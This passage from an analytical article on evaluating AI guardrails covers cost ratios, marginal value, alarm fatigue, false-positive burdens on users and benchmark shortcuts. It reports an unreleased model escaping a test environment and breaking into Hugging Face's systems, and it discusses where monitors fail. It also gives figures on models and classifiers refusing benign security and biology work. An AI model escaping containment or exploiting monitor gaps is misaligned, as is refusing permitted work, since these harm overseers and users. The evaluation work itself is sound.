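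A monitor model's scores on general task benchmarks are even less informative. A test of knowledge or coding yields neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate, so its scores can't be used in the expected-cost formula. They are also an unreliable proxy for those rates. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' general benchmark results with how well they judged safety on three datasets, and found that none consistently predicted it. For example, Tiny-Aya ranked first on the Korean part of a knowledge test but last at judging safety in Korean.

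Ovalle and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single network. Simple classifiers trained on its 18th layer detected violations better than those trained on its 32nd and last layer, so the team built their guard from the first 18 layers. General ability probably helps a monitor up to a point, but the only way to learn a monitor's error rates is to test it on both violations and benign items.

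### Marginal value

So far, we have counted every violation a guardrail flags as a benefit. But some of those violations would have done no harm without the guardrail, because the model would have refused the request or another safeguard would have stopped it. A guardrail's marginal value is the harm it prevents that would otherwise have occurred.

Suppose the model refuses 80 of the 100 violations by itself. A flags 90 violations, but if the model would have refused 79 of those anyway, A prevents only 11. It still raises 9,999 false alarms, although they do slightly less added harm if the model would also have refused some of those benign requests. A is then better than no guardrail only if a miss is more than 909 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 111. If B's 60 catches include six that the model would have answered, A is better than B only if a miss is more than 1,900 times as bad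 as a false alarm, up from 317.

The order can reverse. A might flag all 80 of the refused violations and ten others, while B flags 48 of the refused violations and twelve others. B would then be worth more at every cost ratio, even though its detection rate is 30 percentage points lower.

Real monitors have this kind of overlap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, with every threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In the version of the test where the model answered most often, it answered 340 of the harmful requests at least once in eight tries. Each monitor caught between 1.1 and 6.4 times as large a share of the refused requests as of the answered ones. Llama Guard 3 had the largest gap, catching 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Only about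 one in seven of the requests it caught was one the model would have answered. AUROC was little help in spotting this. WildGuard's was 0.96, yet it missed 53% of the answered requests.

Combining all seven monitors worked less well than using the best one alone. Of 344 requests that the model answered in some version of the test, the combination let through 184 and the best single monitor let through 153, both with false positives capped at 1%.

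Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. That is right for a filter that only blocks, but a monitor's flag on a refused request can still lead to an investigation of the account behind it. Refusals also vary between attempts, so a request the model refused eight times may succeed on the ninth.

Counting how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model is a start, but it doesn't measure the guardrail's marginal value. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. With the same guardrail and models, the guardrail's share of all refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on what text it received. The 99% came from a test setup that gave it information no deployed guardrail would have. A high share needn't mean that the guardrail prevented much, because the model might have refused many of the blocked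 requests itself.

Measuring what a guardrail prevents requires running the system with and without it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a guard called GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests. But the model it protected, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave only six harmful answers without a guardrail, so the guard prevented six. With Pixtral-12B, the same guard cut harmful answers from 60 to two, preventing 58. A guardrail's marginal value therefore depends on the model it protects, and an operator who changes the model has to measure it again. If a coding agent's guardrail would replace a person who approves each action, the baseline has to account for the violations that person would have stopped.

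### Reporting results when people disagree about costs

An evaluator doesn't know every operator's cost ratio, but can show how a comparison comes out across many of them. In medicine, the usual method is decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It plots a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = b × d − (1 − b) × f × a / m

Net benefit is the share of items that are caught violations, minus a penalty for false alarms. Doctors express the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm as a threshold probability. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of serious cancer is above 10%. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

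For the guardrails in the example, net benefit per million exchanges looks like this:

| A miss costs | A | B | C (never flag) | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −1,910 | −40 | 0 | −199,880 |
| 10 false alarms | −910 | 10 | 0 | −99,890 |
| 100 false alarms | −10 | 55 | 0 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 80 | 59.5 | 0 | −900 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 89.9 | 60 | 0 | 90 |

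The result is measured in violations caught. At a ratio of 100, B is as good as catching 55 violations with no false alarms, and A is worse than having no guardrail. To account for the model's own refusals, the evaluator would count only the violations that would have succeeded without the guardrail.

Vickers and colleagues warn against finding the range where a model does best and then recommending that range. People should first agree on a reasonable range for how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and only then compare the options. If everyone accepts that a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad, B is the best choice throughout, and they needn't agree on an exact figure. If the range is 100 to 10,000, it doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

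One can average over the range, but the result depends on how one weights the ratios. Flores and colleagues propose scores that average the expected cost over plausible ratios only. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out that net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant as the ratio changes, whereas a common type of cost curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. At any one threshold the two methods favour the same model, but their averages over several thresholds aren't comparable. Both methods also treat scores as true probabilities, which few guardrail scores are. Millard and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second curve that shows the best net benefit the model could reach after recalibration.

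Drummond and Holte's cost curves deal with an uncertain base rate at the same time. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the two costs in one number between 0 and 1:

x = b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × a)

The vertical axis is expected cost, as a fraction of the cost of getting every item wrong. Holte and Drummond, in *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, draw the curve for one threshold as a straight line from the false-positive rate at the left edge to the miss rate at the right edge. A's line runs from 0.01 to 0.10 and B's from 0.0005 to 0.40. The lines cross at x = 0.031, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 317 with 100 violations per million, or 32 with 1,000 per million.

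The line for never flagging rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. A guardrail is useful only where its line lies below both. Drummond and Holte show how easily researchers can miss this. They approximately repeated part of a published comparison of training methods, which had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On the dataset they tried, the classifiers did worse at 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 than a rule that gives every item the same label.

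For guardrails the plot needs a stretched horizontal axis, because with 100 violations per million every cost ratio up to 1,000 falls in the leftmost 9%. Cost curves also don't handle shifts within a class, which *Elaboration on Two Points*, a defence of the method, concedes are still an unsolved problem. If users turn to a kind of violation that the guardrail detects less often, the guardrail's line moves and the old plot no longer applies.

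### When a miss could be a catastrophe

One objection to this approach is that nobody can estimate the harm from letting through a request that leads to a mass-casualty attack. There may be no past cases to learn from, and honest estimates could differ by a factor of thousands. Multiplying such a guess by an uncertain base rate gives a figure that looks far more exact than it is.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An operator who chooses B over A is acting as if a miss is less than 317 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody has done the calculation. Vickers and colleagues argue similarly that in medicine, a model that predicts risk can't guide a decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low.

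That reply is correct but limited, because the figure of 317 assumes 100 violations per million exchanges. At ten per million, the same choice would imply a ratio of up to about 3,170. Choosing a threshold commits the operator only to a view of the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio, which is roughly the expected harm per exchange measured in false alarms. That view can also be wrong, even if the operator knows the threshold implies it.

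Still, the objection doesn't justify going back to F1 or accuracy, which also have built-in cost ratios. Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't help either. Drummond and Holte's formula requires finite costs, and with an infinite one, any guardrail that ever misses a violation would be unacceptable. In the example, flagging everything is already the best choice when the cost ratio is above about 99,000. Anthropic came close to that choice for one subject when it launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked.

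A more serious problem is that an average cost can hide the violations that matter most. Suppose 99 of the 100 violations each cost as much as ten false alarms, and one costs as much as a million. The average is about 10,000 false alarms, which favours A. But nearly all of A's value depends on whether it catches that one violation, and a 90% detection rate across all types is weak evidence that it will.

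This is a good reason to measure detection and set thresholds separately for each type of harm. Ovalle and colleagues' guard makes this possible by giving separate scores for 14 categories. At the 5% limit, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where the best rival caught 65.6%. An operator could set a lower threshold for that category and accept more false alarms there. The harm from those false alarms is easier to estimate than the harm from a catastrophe, because false alarms happen every day and researchers can observe their effects on reviewers and users.

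## What studies of people say about the cost of false alarms

False alarms can also make people worse at catching violations, which the formula above leaves out. People may respond late or not at all, approve or dismiss alarms by habit, or miss more of the real ones because real ones are rare. These effects have different remedies, and the evidence for them comes from different jobs. None of the alarm studies below tested people reviewing an AI guardrail's flags, so their relevance depends on how similar the work is to reviewing those flags.

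### Security analysts

The most similar job is probably being an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates alarms from an organization's networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Staff estimates of precision varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, and another said 50 in 200.

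The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark about their own centre. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most false alarms to "benign triggers" rather than detector errors. In a benign trigger, a rule matches exactly what it was written to match, but the activity is legitimate. For example, one rule correctly reports outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly keep. The guardrail equivalent is a request for attack code from someone hired to test a company's defences. A better classifier can't prevent that false alarm unless it also has information about who is asking.

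Interviewees said they lost respect for alarms that came without an explanation. But some analysts who monitored networks for outside customers forwarded doubtful alarms to be safe instead of dismissing them. The customers then had to check those alarms themselves.

This is evidence of what analysts recruited through their managers believe, not of how many attacks they missed. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier interview study, found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may be about whether a benign trigger counts as a false positive.

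Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations center over four years. That is about 79,000 a day, too many for any team to read one by one.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have better counts of false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded about 2.56 million monitor alarms for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days, every alarm in that period. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

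Alarm fatigue is the desensitization that follows from frequent false alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a widely reported death in 2010. Low-heart-rate alarms sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

It is harder to show how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers lack evidence on the size of the relationship and don't agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the sample was small and days worked are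 a crude measure of exposure.

For *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. No action was required for 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. The more of these no-action alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

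The study was observational, so workload could explain part of the delay, because a demanding patient sets off more alarms and also keeps the nurse busier. Response times are also hard to interpret. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of newborn intensive care, nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, probably often because their care had triggered the alarm.

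### Slow and missing responses

Experiments can control how many alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people a task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms that were real a quarter of the time. This is the "cry wolf" effect in its plainest form. If staff behaved the same way towards a guardrail with 90% detection and a precision of 8%, they would act on only about 7% of violations. (That precision is well outside the range the experiment tested.)

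The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or answered them later. Controllers had their own view of the traffic and didn't depend on the alarm, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before it sounded.

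The cry-wolf effect probably carries over to engineers or security staff who receive guardrail alerts while doing something else, especially since most of them have no other way to see what the AI system is doing. It is less relevant to moderators whose whole job is to work through a queue of flags, because too many false alarms would first cause a backlog.

### Approval by habit

A person can respond promptly to every alarm without judging any of them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. The override rate doesn't measure mistakes, because overriding an irrelevant alert is correct. We would expect a high rate both from careful doctors with a bad alarm system and from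 doctors who have stopped reading the alerts.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own centre. The employees correctly told true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. They may have relied on experience they couldn't easily put into words, or on a sense of which alarms are usually false, and accuracy alone can't show which. A sense of which alarms are usually false would fail on an attack that looks like a familiar false alarm.

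Permission prompts from coding agents, discussed later, closely resemble drug alerts. Both interrupt a task the person wants to finish, usually warn about something harmless, and can be dismissed with a click. Guardrail flags sent to reviewers are less similar, because reading them is the reviewers' task. An operator can test whether reviewers are dismissing flags out of habit by adding known violations to the queue and counting how many they let through.

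### Missing what is rare

Careful reviewers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Later studies disagreed about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their last answer, and the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses came from pressing a key too quickly. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people became more willing to answer "no target" but no worse at telling targets from other objects.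 Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped correct this.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

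In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar pattern when people handled email rather than searched images. Participants handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages. The effect therefore probably applies to guardrail reviewers too, though its size for them is unknown.

Reviewers are affected by the guardrail's precision rather than the base rate in all traffic. In the earlier example, guardrail A flagged 90 violations among 10,089 items (0.9%) and B flagged 60 among 560 (11%). With the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, reviewers would find about 63 of A's violations and 50 of B's. A's lead would shrink from 30 violations to about 13, and A would be better than B only if a miss were roughly 750 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 317. The exact numbers are only illustrative,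 since the miss rates come from people looking for tools in pictures, but they show why sending reviewers more flags catches fewer extra violations than the guardrail's detection rate suggests.

### Users who are wrongly blocked

When a guardrail blocks requests automatically, false alarms burden users instead of reviewers. Security work is especially likely to trigger them because defenders ask about the same techniques as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. This rate rose to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to attack). It was also higher when students said they were authorized, at 21.8% compared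 with 11.6% for the other prompts.

These rates have a clear denominator, but they cover models released in 2024 and count the models' own refusals, not blocks by a separate guardrail. The evidence about current guardrails is less systematic.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a case from July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the forensic request was refused. Having to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco's account is second-hand and doesn't say which cloud model was used or whether a guardrail or the model itself refused.

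In July, Anthropic listed incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5's security classifiers are not meant to block. Under that policy, blocking a request like Hugging Face's would probably be a false positive.

Complaints about Fable 5 itself began when it launched in June. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported that the safeguards had flagged a user's sessions at the word "Hello". In November, an engineer wrote in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) about asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model.

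*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of 15 in computer security and none of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The block rate on similar high-school biology questions was probably above 80%, while the rate across mathematics, philosophy and econometrics could still be as high as about 6%. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many questions the testers took from each subject.

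### Anthropic's reply, and what complaints can show

Anthropic told The Register that its safeguards had been too stringent. In a statement to Fortune (2026), it apologized for making one set of them, against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier models, invisible to users. It also warned in that statement that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then announced a classifier that blocked a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

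Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a better approach than counting complaints. The company sampled security-related traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of those the new safeguards would block. This shows what share of legitimate sessions would be blocked, which a count of complaints can't. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The result depends on how well the language model labelled the sessions, and people who use Fable 5.1 may ask for different things than users of the older models did.

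Complaints alone can't be used to estimate a guardrail's false-positive rate, because they don't include the total number of legitimate requests. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a guardrail can block legitimate work, and several similar ones can help developers decide where to look. But at ten million requests a day, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would block about a thousand requests daily, enough to fill a forum with complaints. A rate a hundred times higher might produce no more complaints if most users just rephrased their requests. Users also rarely complain about safeguards they can't see.

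Complaints don't show that a guardrail catches violations either. In a statement defending Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic called them "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Those complaints are evidence that the safeguards block too much, but a guardrail can block schoolwork and still miss a well-disguised attack. The statement's better evidence is the thousands of hours testers spent trying to get past the safeguards.

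A false-positive rate doesn't count blocks that the policy requires, but these take up just as much of users' time. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because it still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

### What happens after the flag

How much time the user loses depends mostly on what the guardrail does with a flagged request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a comparison by the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every flagged question as a failure. With the same guardrail, refusing flagged questions instead of rerouting them lowered the score by nearly 38 percentage points. On Vals AI's overall index the difference was only 0.22 points,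 so a user outside the flagged subjects would barely have noticed it.

Rerouting does little harm when the weaker model can do the job, as it mostly could on these exam questions. It does more harm when the user needs an ability that only the stronger model has, and it can mislead users who don't notice the switch. Some evaluators who ran Fable 5 in Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model had answered.

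A retry that works takes a person a few seconds. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the prompts that claimed authorization, removing any mention of it, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Rephrasing helped, but well over half of the refusals would have remained. An agent working alone may not retry at all. In the exam-question test, a block appeared as an error message, and the testers warn that one such error can halt a larger job involving several agents.

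These differences directly affect the choice of threshold. The 317 ten-second retries in the earlier example wasted less than an hour. If each false alarm instead required half an hour of manual work, the 317 alarms would waste about 159 hours, and guardrail A would have to prevent much worse violations to be a better choice than B.

Exemptions for trusted users can reduce the burden of false alarms, but applying for one is also a burden. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. An exemption that takes that long doesn't help a security team in the middle of an incident.

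Acting against a whole account is the most disruptive response, because it also stops all the work that the guardrail would have let through. False flags also add up across requests. Suppose a user sends 2,000 benign requests a month and the false-positive rate is 0.05% per request. If errors are independent, the user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that month. Even a rule that suspended accounts after three flags in a month would suspend about 8% of such users every month. The rate would be far higher for security professionals and biologists, because their false flags cluster instead of occurring at random.

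## What labelled benchmarks can and cannot show

To find out how often a guardrail wrongly flags biologists, an evaluator needs biologists' requests with reliable labels. A labelled benchmark is a collection of items, each labelled as a violation or benign, so the evaluator can calculate detection and false-positive rates by counting. Whether those rates are informative about live use depends on where the items and labels came from.

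### How benchmarks are assembled

Real violations are rare and usually private, so people who build benchmarks mostly write their own examples or have language models write them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and social media, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. Models with little safety training then wrote items that broke each rule. For the benign half, a model rewrote violations to obey the rule while keeping the same topic. This produced over 100,000 items.

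Many other benchmarks are also close to balanced. In the ten public test sets that Ovalle and colleagues ran their guard on, 46% of requests and 44% of responses are harmful. Balance saves a lot of labelling, because at a natural rate of 1 violation in 1,000 items, a benchmark with 1,000 violations would need a million labels.

However, precision, F1, accuracy and the flag rate all depend on the share of violations, so they apply only to the benchmark. At a 5% false-positive limit, Ovalle and colleagues' guard has a precision of 93% on their test set, but it would have less than 2% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The meaning of a calibrated score also changes with the base rate. An item with a 50% chance of being a violation in the test set would have about a 0.1% chance at the lower base rate.

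Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC don't depend on the share of violations in a test set, but they do depend on the kinds of violation and benign item it contains. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 test by a security company's research team, ran 1,000 benign prompts through three cloud platforms with every filter at its strictest setting. The input filters blocked 1 prompt on Platform 1, 6 on Platform 2 and 131 on Platform 3. Of those 131, 95 were maths questions. If maths questions had made up a quarter of the set, Platform 3 would have blocked 38% of them and about 5% of everything else. Its overall rate of 13.1% would then be too low for a tutoring service and too high for a photo agency.

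The share of violations caught varies just as much. In POLY-GUARD, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of violations in cybersecurity and 7.5% in code generation. Some of that gap probably comes from a difference in policy, since Llama Guard was trained on its own list of harms and Kang and colleagues took their rules from other documents.

### Classifiers that recognize the dataset

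Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, because the two are easier to collect separately. A classifier trained on a mixture of these datasets can do well without learning what a violation is. For example, if all the office emails in the training data are benign, it can label them correctly just by recognizing that they are office emails.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this could matter, using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that an agent reads. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, of which six had only violations, five had only benign items and six had both. The guardrail was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model.

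In ordinary cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the data, trains on four fifths, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been the test set. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 by this method and 0.997 on the test splits that six of the datasets provide. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this until each has been left out once. AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which a benign item outscored a violation rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

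| Model the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The cross-validation scores gave no warning of this. Llama's was the lowest of the four, yet it came second on unfamiliar datasets.

Results for single datasets, at a threshold of 0.5, are more striking. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. The two samples of emails differ, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold change. Detection was also uneven. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, the Llama probe caught 99% and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

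The probe may have been recognizing datasets, since the activations contained enough information to identify them. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset an item came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many separate features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

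To see whether guardrails rely on such information, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder features and measured how much each feature's weight shrank when one dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) lost more than half their weight for at least one left-out dataset, and Fomin calls these features shortcuts. The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and with other reasonable cutoffs the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56%.

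Deleting the 14 shortcuts hardly changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin is therefore right not to claim that shortcuts cause the drop. An unfamiliar dataset also contains unfamiliar attacks, labelled under someone else's definition of a violation, and these would be harder even for a classifier that used no shortcuts. Some of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. For an operator, though, the size of the drop matters more than its cause, because live traffic is also data that the guardrail hasn't trained on.

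None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap:

| Remedy | Change in overall result, in points |
|---|---|
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training against an opponent that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing violations and benign items | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, mildly | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, strongly | −1.0 |
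| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |

Removing the directions that identify a dataset from the activations raised accuracy on one set of malicious emails by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset must also help to identify violations. Fomin's tuning wasn't exhaustive, and a better remedy may exist.

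Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overstate accuracy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of the collection, and all were benign, so leaving out one benign dataset could still leave copies of its prompts in the training data.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

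Guards built by fine-tuning a language model have the same weakness. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained one design separately on each of three datasets. On ToxicChat, it had an F1 of 82.3 after training on ToxicChat's training split, and 71.8 and 68.0 after training on the other two datasets. They also point out that GuardReasoner, a rival guard, had trained on data from all three sources. Its scores in that comparison therefore don't show how it handles unfamiliar data.

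The choice of training data can affect a guard's score even on an unfamiliar test. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, a guard that classifies a prompt by how a model's activations change from layer to layer. Its Llama version had an F1 of 97.6 on HarmBench after training on the WildGuardMix dataset, but 84.9 after training on the Aegis dataset.

Leakage, where test items or close copies of them appear in the training data, is a more direct problem, but it is easy to misdiagnose. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, and treats this as evidence of memorization. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, and the violations in JBB-Behaviors are plain harmful requests. Fomin found that it also flagged none of the harmful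 requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, while catching every attempt to extract a password. A detector with a different target would score zero on JBB-Behaviors even if it had memorized nothing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, reports a performance drop of 57.2% on newly written prompts, and suggests leakage as a possible cause. But new prompts can also be harder. A cleaner check for leakage is to remove the test items that resemble training data and see whether the result changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) did this, using word overlap to identify the items. Its criterion, set in advance, was that leakage would not explain the main finding if removing these items changed it by less than 10%. The change was below 10%.

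### Easy and hard benign prompts

Many papers measure false positives on prompts from tests of general ability, because these prompts are plentiful and clearly harmless. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran HERALD on seven sets of such prompts, with four underlying models.

| Benign set | False positives, lowest to highest of the four versions |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% |
| Codex (programming) | 0% |
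| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.3–0.6% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.4–0.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 0–1.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.1–2.9% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 2.9–6.1% |
| Average of the seven | 1.1–1.4% |

The average false-positive rate across the seven test sets is under 1.5% for every version of the guard, but it gives school maths the same weight as general instructions. Alpaca is probably the closest of the seven to what people type into a chatbot, and its false-positive rate is two to five times the average. Adding two more maths sets would have lowered the average without changing the guard.

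Hard benign sets have the opposite bias. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble violations, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and OR-Bench is a much larger collection of similar prompts written by a language model. These prompts help show where a guardrail goes wrong, for instance whether it reacts to single words. They don't estimate the false-positive rate in use, because they were chosen for being easy to mistake for violations.

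If a share h of benign traffic is of the hard kind, the overall rate is

false-positive rate = h × (rate on hard items) + (1 − h) × (rate on ordinary items)

Suppose h is 0.5%. One guardrail flags 20% of hard items and 0.05% of ordinary ones, so its overall rate is 0.15%. Another flags only 5% of hard items but 0.3% of ordinary ones, so its overall rate is 0.32%. The second looks four times better on the hard set but would wrongly flag about twice as many requests in use. If the operator's users were mostly security staff and h were 10%, however, the first would have an overall rate of 2% and the second 0.8%.

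### Comparing guards at a fixed limit

Comparing guards at their default settings mixes up how well they recognize violations with how readily they flag. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, default false-positive rates on safe requests ranged from 4.8% for one guard to 29.3% for another. The researchers therefore held every model to the same limit, choosing the lowest threshold for each that flagged no more than 5% of safe items, then repeated this at 10%.

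| Share of harmful items caught | Requests, 5% limit | Requests, 10% limit | Responses, 5% limit | Responses, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 84.4% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
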